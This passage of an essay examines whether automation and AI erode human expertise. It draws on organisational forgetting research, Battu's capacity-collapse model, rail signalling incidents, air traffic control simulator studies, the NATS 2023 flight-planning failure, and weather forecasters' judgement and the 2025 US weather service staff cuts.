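An inspectorate's output is harder to measure than a shipyard's because nobody can count the accidents that inspections prevent. If track inspectors report 30% fewer defects than they did five years ago, the track may be better, or the inspectors may be missing more. Applying the standard model to the number of inspections would show how quickly people inspect, which could easily improve while they got worse at noticing defects. Output can be misleading even for the shipyards, where part of the measured gain in productivity came from building lower-quality ships.

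Two studies come closer to the work of oversight, and their findings differ. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* used seven years of project data from an architectural engineering firm and found "virtually no depreciation of knowledge". Engineers exercise similar technical judgement to inspectors, and they leave drawings and calculations that their successors can consult. But the firm had a steady flow of projects, so the result is reassuring mainly for institutions that keep practising. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined quality instead of output across 2,732 improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer, and found that forgetting did affect the gains. Quality is the part of an inspectorate's performance that matters most, and an output count would not show its decline.

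The monthly rates from shipbuilding and aircraft therefore can't be applied precisely to oversight, but the distinction between people who stay, leave and join still applies because it doesn't depend on what the organisation makes. A regulator could also measure its own rate of forgetting better than an economist can measure a factory's. Each year, it could have two inspectors check the same track independently, or have them examine a test section with known faults. The number of faults they missed would directly measure capacity, regardless of the network's condition.

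Without such a test, an institution may not realise that it has forgotten anything. According to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, the Leiden researcher Wout Broekema thinks that organisations learn and forget in cycles, and that their knowledge appears to accumulate only because learning is active and visible and forgetting is not. His paper *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context* (2025) deals with organisational forgetting in public policy.

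### Knowledge that goes with its holders

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined an extreme case of organisational forgetting, the possible loss of the ability to design nuclear weapons. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who had physics textbooks, drawings, test records and powerful computer programs but said these were not enough. The programs only approximated a nuclear explosion, and designers had to judge when to trust a prediction and how far a new design could safely depart from a tested one. They had learned that judgement from older colleagues and from seeing their own predictions succeed or fail in tests.

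MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design work stopped, and the last designers died without passing on this judgement, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented". For a later generation, building them would be more like inventing them again than copying them. A ban on testing might have some of the same effect even if the laboratories stayed open. They cited the history of how the bomb spread as evidence. The Soviet Union had a spy's detailed description of the American plutonium bomb and still needed about four years after the war to explode its own.

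That history can also support the opposite conclusion. The Soviet programme succeeded without the American team, and so did others. Much of the delay came from building reactors and producing plutonium, which takes years however good the designers are. In an experiment that began in 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and within three years they produced a credible design. Nobody built it, so the experiment did not test practical manufacturing skills. But it suggests that reinvention is much easier for people who know it can be done and have modern science to draw on.

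In a smaller American case, the nuclear weapons agency lost the ability to make a classified material, codenamed Fogbank, that it needed for refurbished warheads. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The agency eventually managed to make it again, after years of work and tens of millions of dollars in extra costs. Recovery depended on a government that was willing to pay heavily for it, and few inspectorates have that kind of backing.

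Inspectors' knowledge, unlike that of weapons designers, isn't secret, so a railroad that has lost its inspectors can hire from another railroad or borrow instructors from abroad. This works less well if every railroad adopts the same machines and lets its inspectors go in the same decade.

### A model with a point of no return

A recent theoretical model describes how a loss could outlast its cause. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, treats the human ability to deal with unfamiliar problems as a stock that use renews. The relevant use is what Battu calls exploratory activity: diagnosing a problem independently, trying alternatives and revising a first answer. In the simplest version of the model,

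rate of change of *z* = *ηsz*²(1 − *z*) − *ρ*(1 − *s*)*z*.

Here *z* is capacity and *s* is the amount of exploratory activity, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term is the capacity gained through practice, and *η* measures how well practice builds it. The second term is the capacity lost through disuse, at a speed set by *ρ*. If people stop exploring altogether, only the second term is left, and capacity decays at a constant rate, as in the standard model.

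The important difference is that *z* is squared, so an hour of practice builds much less skill when little capacity remains. A learner in a depleted inspectorate has few mentors, routines or experienced colleagues to learn from.

In the model, AI use reduces exploratory activity. When AI use is moderate, gains and losses of capacity balance at two levels. The upper level is stable, and capacity returns to it after a disturbance unless it has dropped below the lower level. That lower level is a tipping point, below which capacity falls to zero. As AI takes over more of the exploring, the upper level falls and the tipping point rises until the two meet and disappear, in what is called a saddle-node bifurcation. Beyond that amount of AI use, no positive level of capacity can be sustained.

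| AI use, from 0 to 1 | Capacity settles at | Capacity collapses if it falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.58 | 54% | 46% |
| 0.6 | nothing | collapses from any level |

*Calculated from the illustrative values in Battu's paper.*

An institution that moved down this table one step at a time would lose a modest amount of capacity at each of the early steps, then lose all of it after one more step of the usual size. Withdrawing the AI afterwards may not help. If capacity has dropped below 5% by the time AI use returns to zero, it keeps falling, even though the same institution with the same rules once held steady at 95%. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. In this model, the tipping point is the reversibility threshold. To recover, the institution would have to raise capacity back above it through apprenticeships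 or intensive retraining, or temporarily make practice more effective.

The decline may also stay hidden. Battu assumes that people keep performing well on familiar work, and that low capacity shows mainly when circumstances change and they have to abandon an established routine. Their chance of managing this falls steeply as capacity declines. Halving capacity roughly squares the chance, so one in a hundred becomes one in ten thousand.

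How worrying this is depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Battu describes the paper's figures as illustrations and did not fit them to any real institution. With those figures, the point of no return is remote. If all practice stopped and capacity faded at 4% a month, as in the aircraft estimate, capacity would take just over six years to fall from 95% to the point of no return at 5%. But if practice built capacity only a quarter as well, an institution without AI would settle at 77% and its point of no return would be 23%. If practice then stopped, capacity could fall from one to the other in two and a half years.

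The result also assumes that a single number can represent every part of an institution's capacity. It assumes that AI replaces human exploration; if AI prompts people to consider more possibilities, capacity rises instead of falling. Rebuilding must become disproportionately harder as capacity falls, or recovery is smooth. Finally, the result assumes that no help arrives from outside, so an institution that has lost all its capacity cannot regain any. The volunteers who reopened the Lizard lookout are a counterexample to that last assumption.

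Whether the loss is permanent depends mostly on the assumption about rebuilding, as a companion paper makes clear. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (Battu, 2026) models how people fixate on a solution that a machine suggests before they have thought of their own. Two learners get the same amount of help, one at the start and the other after a period of independent work. The learner with early help ends up more fixated, provided that people generate their own ideas faster than a fixation wears off. But once the help stops, the fixation wears off at a steady rate, with no tipping point. Battu notes that irreversible collapse would need further feedbacks that the model leaves out.

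Battu proposes an experiment to test whether real institutions have such feedbacks. Researchers would bring several teams to the same level of AI use, some of them after a period of much heavier use, and then give every team an unfamiliar problem to solve without help. If only current use matters, the teams should do equally well. If the teams with heavier past use do worse, and retraining closes the gap, that would be evidence for a stock of capacity that depends on history. To find a tipping point, researchers would also have to withdraw the AI and see whether some teams failed to recover through ordinary work, and few employers would volunteer for that test.

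## Can signallers and air traffic controllers take over when the automation fails?

Automation on railways and in air traffic control sometimes fails unexpectedly, and investigators publish detailed accounts of what happened next. These accounts are evidence of how well people manage without the automation, which few employers would test by switching it off.

### What a signaller does

A railway signaller decides where each train goes and when. To send a train along a route, the signaller moves the points, which switch trains from one track to another, and then changes the signal from red. A safety system called the interlocking keeps the signal red if the points are in the wrong position or the route conflicts with another train's. Signallers also close lines for track workers, check on camera that level crossings are clear, and tell farmers by telephone whether they have time to drive across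 the track.

In degraded working, a fault may keep a signal red even though the line ahead is clear. The signaller can then authorise the driver by radio to pass the signal. The interlocking can't fully protect that movement, so the signaller has to check the points, the crossings and the other trains, often while drivers wait and delays build up.

Britain uses three generations of signalling equipment. In a lever-frame box, the signaller pulls levers that traditionally moved the points through a mechanical linkage. A control panel replaces the levers with switches on a diagram of the track. Computer workstations arrived in the 1980s and, according to Balfe, Sharples and Wilson in *Impact of automation*, made automatic route setting possible. This software uses the timetable to set routes. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of signallers' trust in the software, calls it "an invisible operator"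 that can run every timetabled train in normal conditions. The signaller monitors it and steps in when it makes a poor choice.

### What the 2020 investigation found

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) looks for the causes of British rail accidents without assigning blame. Its *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations* (2020) examined cases in which safety depended largely on a signaller's decision. At the time, the infrastructure company Network Rail had about 5,200 signalling staff at roughly 500 locations. About 60% of the locations were lever-frame boxes, just under a third mainly used panels, and the rest mainly used workstations.

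The investigators combined 20 of RAIB's own reports, 19 industry reports and 298 entries from Network Rail's incident logs. They also watched and interviewed signallers at four locations. They sorted the incidents into five types and compared them across the three kinds of equipment.

| Type of incident | Lever frame | Panel | Workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signaller lets someone cross as a train approaches | 16 | 13 | 16 |
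| Train in a section closed for track workers | 32 | 85 | 61 |
| Person trapped inside crossing barriers | 1 | 36 | 27 |
| Train passes a locally controlled crossing with barriers up | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Other dangerous train movement | 12 | 15 | 4 |
| All | 65 | 152 | 116 |

*Incidents in RAIB's comparison, mostly from 2014 to 2018.*

There were only four dangerous train movements at workstations, compared with about eleven expected from the workstations' share of all incidents. RAIB suggests that automatic route setting may be the reason. But software that prevents routine mistakes can lower this count even if signallers are getting worse at directing trains without it.

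The incident counts can't show which equipment is safer or whether automation erodes skill, because RAIB lacked reliable figures for how many crossings and other hazards each type of location handled. Lever-frame boxes, which have the oldest equipment, had about one incident for every five boxes, while workstation centres had nearly three each. But a centre has about five workstations on average, and each one controls a much larger area than a lever-frame box. The figure per workstation is about 0.6, lower than for a panel location.

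Automatic route setting allows one signaller to control many more trains, but overriding it creates extra work. RAIB found signallers especially vulnerable to mistakes when their workload jumps after a quiet period. Those using the software also felt detached from the work and got little feedback about its decisions. Some kept it off certain routes by using reminder devices, which are normally used to stop a signaller from sending trains into a closed section. Network Rail's methods for predicting workload at a new workstation did not capture the thinking and monitoring involved, so the company may have given signallers more work than they could handle in a failure.

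The most common factor in the 39 investigation reports was what RAIB calls experiential knowledge, a form of tacit knowledge. It came up 18 times, ahead of equipment design (15) and workload (14), and was especially prominent at workstation centres. For example, a signaller has to judge how long a train will take to reach a farm crossing when the display shows only that the train is somewhere in a long section of track. Signallers generally work out their own rules for this or copy colleagues. Network Rail's research suggested that they get only about half of such knowledge from official documents.

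Training was also weak. Signalling schools taught general principles and left local managers to teach the rest, but many of these managers had no qualification in training or assessment. Network Rail estimated that a manager's basic duties took 68 hours a week, and 44% of these managers left the role within 14 months. Some larger centres had simulators but used them only for new signallers and those who already needed extra help, so experienced staff missed a safe way to practise rare failures.

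### Tinsley's crossing

On 7 August 2015, a signaller at a workstation in Lincoln was dealing with an equipment fault near Spalding. It affected two level crossings about two miles apart. Trains reached Tinsley's crossing first and then South Drove, where an attendant had taken over the barriers. Tinsley's barriers still worked, but the signal protecting the crossing was stuck at red. The signaller therefore had to lower them before authorising a train to pass the signal. RAIB gives the sequence:

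1. The signaller told the attendant at South Drove to lower the barriers there.
2. A passenger train stopped at the red signal before Tinsley's.
3. The signaller radioed the driver with permission to pass it, and explained the arrangements at South Drove.
4. Neither the signaller's instructions nor the warning to the driver covered Tinsley's, and the signaller had not lowered its barriers.
5. The train went over Tinsley's before the barriers were fully down. An approaching car had stopped for the red road lights, which had begun flashing only just before.

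Normally, the signal protecting such a crossing stays red until the barriers are down and the crossing is clear. The fault removed that protection and left the signaller to remember the barriers. The industry's investigators concluded that the signaller had concentrated on the broken crossing and overlooked the working one. They also noted that the signaller had not used route cards, which help staff check a route during degraded working.

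Bainbridge's argument predicts this kind of failure, but it doesn't show that skills had decayed. A skilled person can also forget one of several steps when distracted by another problem.

### Missing practice without automation

Signallers who set every route by hand also make mistakes in degraded working. On 14 December 2017, a freight train broke down near the lever-frame box at Heaton Norris, outside Stockport, and kept the signals red for two passenger trains on neighbouring lines. The signaller gave both drivers permission to proceed without noticing that the points were still set to send one train across the other's path. One driver saw the points and stopped. The other train crossed over at 30 mph and narrowly missed the first train.

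This signaller worked without automatic route setting. The industry's investigators blamed time pressure, distraction, poor communication, the layout of the signal box and weak management of signallers' competence. Daily manual work evidently doesn't give people enough practice at handling failures, because the ordinary procedures differ from the ones they need when something breaks. If an institution keeps its manual operators but never rehearses breakdowns, they may be less able to take over than it expects.

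Partial automation contributed to the derailment at Bognor Regis on 22 October 2020, but not by eroding a skill. Between 2009 and 2012, Network Rail had fitted electric motors to many of the station's points but kept the old levers. Pulling a lever now only sent a command to a motor to move the points. That morning a battery failed, leaving the motors too little power to finish moving them. The signaller checked the levers against an informal reference sheet, saw that they were in the right positions, and authorised a train to pass a red signal. The indicator lights above the levers were probably blank, a sign that the points were not in a safe position. The train derailed at about 5 mph, with no injuries.

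According to the official account, *Passenger train derailment at Bognor Regis station, West Sussex, 22 October 2020* (2020), the signaller had qualified for the signal box only eight months earlier, was probably tired, and had come in at short notice because of chronic staff shortages. The signaller had misunderstood what the levers showed, and some colleagues did not understand all of the levers either. The conversion had changed what a familiar control meant, and the organisation had failed to tell staff about the change.

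A derailment at Knaresborough in 2015 is better evidence that lack of practice matters. The signaller, who worked in signal boxes only occasionally, made a similar mistake, but was covering for absent staff, not for failed automation. Research for Network Rail in 2003 found that inexperienced or trainee signallers made most of the errors studied. This suggests that never having learned a skill matters at least as much as losing it.

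RAIB's findings therefore support regular practice for failures and better ways of passing on local knowledge, but they don't show how fast skills decay. Nor does the experiment by Balfe and colleagues, which compared how people perform with three levels of signalling automation but didn't measure the effects of relying on one for years. To measure decay, researchers would have to test signallers before they started using the software, then test the same people without it several years later.

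In response to the finding about experienced signallers' knowledge, Network Rail planned to build that knowledge into its training by September 2021, but the regulator did not accept that it had done so until June 2025 (Stewart, 2025). By then, Network Rail had commissioned two research projects, written a new procedure for selecting and training signallers, and found a supplier for a simulator that becomes more complex as the trainee advances. Part of the delay came from settling its position on simulators. The regulator based its decision on these changes to training, not on a test of whether signallers now handle failures better.

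### Air traffic controllers in the simulator

Air traffic controllers still make the kind of decisions that automatic route setting has taken over from many signallers. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that existing tools predict flight paths and warn of possible conflicts but don't suggest what to do. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes two likely future arrangements. In one, an AI agent recommends actions to the controller, and in the other, the agent controls the airspace while a person supervises. The paper cites several warnings that controllers would lose skill in the supervisory role.

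Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version of both arrangements in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, with 204 students managing simulated airspace. The task was to spot pairs of aircraft that would come too close together, and all the students first practised it without automation. For half of them, the software then highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths and left them to decide which were dangerous. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. In both groups, the software missed six of the thirty conflicts, and the students had to notice and step in.

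Students with the more powerful software took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but they resolved a similar share of them and raised fewer false alarms. At 510 knots, a typical speed in the simulation, an aircraft covers about 1.7 nautical miles in 12.1 seconds, a third of the required horizontal separation of five nautical miles.

Long-term skill decay can't explain this delay, because the students used the software for only an hour and a half, over three sessions. They were probably following the traffic less closely, like the airline pilots whose minds wandered while the autopilot was flying. The experiment may underestimate the delay in real work, because its software missed one conflict in five, which gave the students good reason to stay alert. A controller might wait years for a serious failure. On the other hand, professional controllers have much more practice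 than students at spotting conflicts.

The students' workload and fatigue also mattered. When someone rated their workload one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.4. The evidence on trust is less consistent. In an earlier experiment, *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2024), people with average or high trust in the software reacted more slowly as their trust increased. The 2025 experiment did not reproduce this, and its participants resolved more of the missed conflicts as their trust rose. Employers therefore have better grounds for limiting workload and fatigue than for trying to make staff distrust the software.

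Manual skill also helps. In *Operator selection for human-automation teaming* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2024), people who were better at judging unaided whether pairs of aircraft would conflict later stepped in faster and more accurately when the automation failed. This supports part of the case against letting manual skills fade, but the experiment compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone whose skill was declining. Much of the variation in performance also had nothing to do with manual skill, so practising conflict detection alone would not make someone a good supervisor.

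### The flight-planning failure of August 2023

Outages often affect systems less visible than the radar screen. In *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, Edwards and Lee interviewed twelve retired Californian controllers about failures. One said that when parts of flight-plan processing go down, "you have to sort of wing it", and everything slows. Britain had a severe failure of this kind on 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday.

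Controllers need each aircraft's route, height and expected times before it reaches them. At NATS, the company that controls most British airspace, software extracts these details from the airlines' flight plans. At 08:32 it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that contained two places with the code DVL, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software treated the American one as the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace. The resulting route made no sense, so the software shut down rather than send bad data to controllers. The backup ran the same software and shut down on the same plan, which left NATS without automatic processing within 20 seconds.

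The human fallback was a small team typing flight plans into seven terminals at Swanwick, in southern England. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel the Civil Aviation Authority appointed, puts the team's capacity at about 60 plans an hour. The software typically handled 700 to 800 in a busy hour. The other control centre, at Prestwick in Scotland, also had terminals, but NATS had trained the staff there to make only minor edits.

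NATS had also stored four hours of flight data, but these went out of date as flights changed times and routes. Staff had to prioritise aircraft already in the air or about to arrive, which left less time for new flights. NATS therefore limited traffic from 11:00 and tightened the limit twice in the next two hours.

| Time limit took effect | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 |
| 12:30 | 60 |
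| 13:00 | 30 |

*Limits for all UK airspace, from the NATS and CAA reports.*

NATS says the first limit was about 75% of expected demand, so the last was only about 6%. Actual traffic was higher because the limits did not cover flights from outside the European region, and staff found 365 other flights they could safely exempt. Engineers restored automatic processing at 14:27, and NATS lifted the remaining limits at 18:03. About three-quarters of the day's planned flights operated. The CAA estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 people, and its review panel puts the likely cost at £75–100 million. NATS found no resulting safety incidents.

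The fallback therefore kept aircraft safe but could not keep most of the traffic moving. Skill decay doesn't seem to have been the reason. Flight-plan processing went from mostly manual in the late 1990s to largely automatic in 2004, but NATS still had people trained to do it by hand. It had too few of them because their normal job was to correct the handful of plans that the software rejected. NATS heard concerns about high turnover and reduced training in the flight-data unit, but concluded that these had not affected the outcome.

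The knowledge needed to repair the software was also scarce. Each engineer on site covered dozens of systems, and a specialist on call at home needed an hour and a half to arrive for a restart that nobody could do remotely. Meanwhile, the faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue, and another system sent it again each time the engineers reconnected the software. The engineers thought they had paused all incoming data, so they ruled out a single bad plan as the cause and looked for a more complicated fault. NATS did not call the manufacturer until 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer understood how the two systems worked together, and within nineteen minutes it had told staff how to isolate the plan.

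NATS considered a much larger manual team uneconomic. It told the CAA panel that matching 80% of the software's capacity would take about 200 extra staff during the busiest seven months and cost £10.75 million a year. It also expected that so much manual typing would introduce dangerous errors. The panel accepted both arguments, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements and to reconsider having specialist engineers on site in busy periods.

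On cost alone, the decision is closer than it may seem, because the extra staff would pay for themselves if they prevented the whole loss from one failure of this size every seven to nine years. The software had run for almost five years before this failure, which is too short a period to estimate a failure rate, and NATS has since fixed the fault. A team working at 80% of normal capacity would have prevented only part of the loss. Training the Prestwick staff to enter full plans would presumably cost far less, but even if it doubled the manual rate, they could enter only about 120 plans an hour.

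## Have weather forecasters kept their independent judgement?

Like the NATS staff who corrected flight plans, weather forecasters have for decades started from a computer forecast and changed it where they think it is wrong. They also score their forecasts against the weather that follows, so we can check whether the changes still help.

### From drawing maps to editing grids

Before computers, a forecaster plotted observations on a map, drew in the fronts and pressure systems, and judged from theory and experience how they would move. Numerical weather prediction took over much of this work. A computer starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere, based on weather balloons, satellites and ground stations, and uses the equations of physics to calculate how it will change. In 1958, American forecasters began to get these calculations early enough to use them. Leonard Snellman, head of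 scientific services for the western region of the US National Weather Service, wrote in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) that national forecasts then improved dramatically.

The calculations have regular errors at particular places, and in the 1970s the service began to correct them with model output statistics (MOS). In its simplest form, a MOS equation looks like this:

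forecast temperature = *a* + *b* × model temperature.

Statisticians choose *a* and *b* by comparing past model output with local thermometer readings. If the model is usually three degrees too warm at one airport, the equation subtracts three degrees. Real MOS equations use many more inputs and also predict rain, cloud and visibility.

In the late 1990s, forecasters stopped writing most forecasts as text and began editing gridded maps of temperature, wind and rain, from which software produces the text. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (Stuart, Market and colleagues, 2006) summarises a forum of up to 200 meteorologists. Some forecasters there said that producing graphics and text could take up more of a shift than working out what the atmosphere was doing.

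*The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* (Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways forecasters can still contribute. They can compare the model's starting conditions with satellite images and spot errors. They can also improve on the model's forecast for the next few hours, when radar shows storms forming, and for extreme events with few precedents in the software's training data. They also explain the danger to the officials who decide whether to close a road or evacuate a town.

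### Snellman's warning

Snellman did not oppose computers, but he saw forecasters handing over their part of the job. A forecaster could arrive at work, accept the computer's guidance, "put this into words, and go home" without using any meteorological knowledge. He called this habit "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly. Incentives encouraged it, since forecasters who departed from the guidance could usually expect criticism if they were wrong but seldom received praise if they were right.

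Snellman admitted that his evidence that forecasts had suffered was thin. The national 30-hour forecasts had stopped improving after 1969. He suspected this was partly because the models had stalled and people had reached the limit of what they could add, and partly because forecasters had become so impressed by the models that they added less. Scores in Chicago had slipped for six years before recovering, but he joked that by similar reasoning an earlier improvement there could be explained by his own departure from the Chicago staff.

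What his region did about the problem is more informative. From December 1975 it scored each office's rain forecasts against MOS, using the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)².

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, MOS gives 50%, and it rains, the forecaster scores 0.09 and MOS scores 0.25. The region ranked its offices by how far they beat MOS and sent them the results every week. That winter its forecasters produced the best rain probabilities the region had ever published, and their lead over MOS in the later forecast periods, up to about 40 hours ahead, was the largest so far.

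The evidence covers a single winter, and the region had no unranked offices for comparison. But if the rankings caused the improvement, the forecasters still had the skill they had stopped using, and a weekly league table was enough to make them use it again.

The region also compared human and MOS forecasts for 16 airports between March and September 1976. The human forecasters did much better at predicting the conditions that matter most to pilots.

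| Dangerous condition | Share MOS predicted | Share forecasters predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud base below 1,000 feet | 11% | 28% |
| Visibility below 3 miles | 13% | about 33% |

*Figures from Snellman.*

A forecaster can raise these percentages by predicting fog more often, so the percentages alone don't prove that the forecasters added value. But the weather service's official scoring method rated the two sets of forecasts about equal because it gave little weight to differences within the worst conditions. A manager who relied on that score would have concluded that the forecasters added nothing.

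### How people compare with the machine now

Automated forecasts have since caught up with human forecasters on ordinary weather. *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* (Baars and Mass, 2005) compared official temperature and rain forecasts at 29 American locations with MOS and with consensus MOS, which averages the MOS forecasts from several models so that their errors partly cancel out. The consensus matched or beat the human forecasters at nearly all the locations on most measures. The forecasters did best against MOS on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal for the season.

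By 2018 the weather service had the National Blend of Models, which combines many models and corrects their errors. UCAR, a university consortium that trains forecasters, describes it as a common starting point for every local office. Mass (2018) showed in *Reforming the National Weather Service, Part 1* that the blend's temperature forecasts were as good as or better than the official ones up to a week ahead. Because forecasters could see automated guidance before making their changes, this result means that the changes brought no improvement on average.

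In reply to Mass's post, a meteorology instructor reported that about 45% of students had beaten the official forecast in class contests over five years, and closer to 60% in the most recent semesters. The instructor attributed this to the students concentrating on two cities while professionals had many other duties. People with enough time can evidently beat the official forecast, though the contests don't show whether the students could beat the blend.

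Human forecasters do better against the models when the weather is dangerous. The *2005 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Franklin, 2006) found that official forecasts of hurricane tracks consistently beat the individual physics-based models and much of the consensus guidance. The models have improved a great deal in the two decades since. Stuart and colleagues argued in 2006 that average error on temperature and rain probably hides what people contribute, because one badly missed storm hardly affects a yearly average. They wanted weather services to score difficult and high-impact forecasts separately.

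None of these comparisons measures whether forecasters have lost their independent judgement. A forecaster who beat MOS in 1976 could lose to the blend today with the same ability, because automated forecasts have improved. As with signallers, only repeated tests without the automation would measure any loss. The scores show that forecasters now have less reason to use their judgement on an ordinary day, which is the condition Snellman feared.

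### Should forecasters leave routine weather to the machine?

Cliff Mass, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Washington, proposed in 2018 that forecasters stop routinely editing forecast grids and let software make most daily forecasts. They would instead watch the next few hours closely, work with local agencies, do research, and step in on the rare occasions when the software fails. Mass pointed to the October 2017 fires in California's wine country, which killed 44 people in weather he considered highly predictable. He believed better communication could have prevented those deaths, and editing next week's temperatures leaves forecasters less time for it.

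The usual reply is that routine work gives forecasters the practice they need to intervene. Snellman compared a forecaster who accepts the guidance until a crisis with an athlete who plays in big games without ever training. One commenter on Mass's post expected forecasters to become complacent and doubted they would notice the models going wrong until it was too late. Another cited Air France 447, whose crew lost control of the airliner in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected.

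The strength of this argument depends on what the routine work teaches. Adjusting a temperature grid is poor practice for recognising a tornado, and Mass would give forecasters more time for severe weather, which is better practice. But working out each day why the atmosphere looks as it does exercises the judgement forecasters need in dangerous weather, even when the weather is calm. The British meteorologist J. S. Sawyer told Snellman that the daily map discussions had stopped after computers arrived, and wondered whether younger forecasters were gaining the same insight. A service could automate the grids and restore the discussions, which seems better than the simplest version of either side's position, although nobody has tested it against the alternatives. An office that sees severe storms only a few times a year would probably need simulations as well.

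The proposal also carries a political risk, because it would move forecasters into the supervising stage, where their posts would be easier to cut. Mass wrote that the service needed people "as much as ever", but one reader of his post concluded that the service could issue its warnings from a few regional offices and save taxpayers millions. Another reader had already warned that managers and politicians might use evidence about temperature and rain to claim that all human forecasting was outdated.

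### AI weather models

An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, so it can make a global forecast in minutes without solving the equations of physics. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put one into regular operation in February 2025. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the US weather service, introduced its own set in December 2025. Both organisations kept their physics-based models running alongside. NOAA said its first version predicted the tracks of tropical storms better but their strength worse, so forecasters still have to decide which model to trust for each question.

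Forecasters usually step in after the models have run. At The Weather Channel, they draw shapes on a map and attach instructions that alter the automated forecast inside them, which the company calls "Human Over the Loop". The National Weather Service gives its forecasters more control over the ordinary forecast, but Stuart and colleagues expected in 2022 that, as models improved, forecasters would probably keep this role only for high-impact events. In 2018, Mass predicted that people would stop contributing directly to forecasts in perhaps ten years.

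The 2022 review also called it a misconception that more automation means fewer people, because people have to build, check and repair the technology. But those people may be programmers, and an agency can employ many programmers while losing its forecasters. Eighteen meteorologists and one engineer who studies how people work with machines wrote the review. They have expert knowledge but also some stake in the answer.

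### The staff losses of 2025

The US weather service lost many of its staff in 2025, and automation was not the main stated reason. *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, cites a February 2025 executive order that mandated staff reductions across federal agencies in the name of efficiency. Fortune (2025) describes the cuts as part of a decade-long Republican effort to privatise many of NOAA's duties. Technology was part of the stated reason for a smaller decision about the meteorologists who advise air traffic controllers. The Federal Aviation Administration said that a new staffing model would probably include 64 of them in field support, partly because of "advances in technology" (Government Executive, 2025).

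The National Weather Service lost about 564 of its 4,369 employees, or 13%, between January and April 2025, according to Commerce Department figures in EconoTimes' *NOAA Workforce Fell Nearly 20% in 2025 as Strong El Niño Nears* (2026). It had already been about 5% below what it considered adequate staffing. After the first wave of departures, 19% of posts in its 122 field offices were vacant, and 52 offices lacked more than a fifth of their staff, according to Scientific American's *How Trump’s National Weather Service Cuts Could Cost Lives*. An office has only 25 to 30 people to cover every hour of the year. The Atlanta Voice reported that the office in Goodland, Kansas, had stopped operating around the clock.

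On 10 April 2025 the service and its staff union signed an agreement on how offices would cope with a shortage of staff. *Weather Service Prepares for ‘Degraded Operations’ Amid Trump Cuts* (Friedman, 2025) reported that specialists would fine-tune fewer forecast updates, and that offices might stop testing new methods and reduce or suspend balloon launches. The shortage left more of the forecast to automation without anyone having decided that the automation was good enough, whereas usually automation comes first and makes staff look unnecessary.

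The staff cuts also reduced the data available to forecasting models. Staff normally launch balloons twice a day, all at the same time, to measure the atmosphere at different heights, and the models use these measurements as their starting picture. Pillion (2025) reported in *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs* that offices had begun to cut launches by March 2025. Many of the gaps were in the middle of the country, upwind of the region where tornadoes are most common. AI models don't remove this problem because they also need an accurate starting picture, and private forecasters rely on NOAA's data too.

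### What the losses did to forecasts

In April 2026 five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City, and one tore through buildings in Ottawa, Kansas. That afternoon the local office had forecast no chance of tornadoes. Offices in the region had missed or delayed several balloon launches that morning, which could have contributed to the missed forecast, according to *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (Dineen, 2026). The agency maintained that its models showed "no evidence of degradation". One missed forecast can't settle whether forecasting has got worse, and the service had trouble with tornadoes long before the cuts. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (2025) found that it had consistently missed its targets for detecting tornadoes and for warning time since 2011, though it usually met its target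 for false alarms.

The evidence from the Texas flood of 4 July 2025 is also ambiguous. The Austin/San Antonio office had six vacancies, three of them created by the government's incentives for staff to leave. One of those three was for the warning coordination meteorologist, who works with local officials before and during emergencies. Nobody had assessed the risk of leaving these posts empty. Staff told the inspector general's investigators that the vacancies had not affected their forecasts, alerts or support for local officials, according to Scripps News. They were well placed to know, but they were also judging their own work. The investigators did find uneven warnings and gaps in communication, areas the coordinator would have worked on. This suggests that the vacancy may have mattered, but it doesn't show that a coordinator would have changed the outcome.

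### Hiring back

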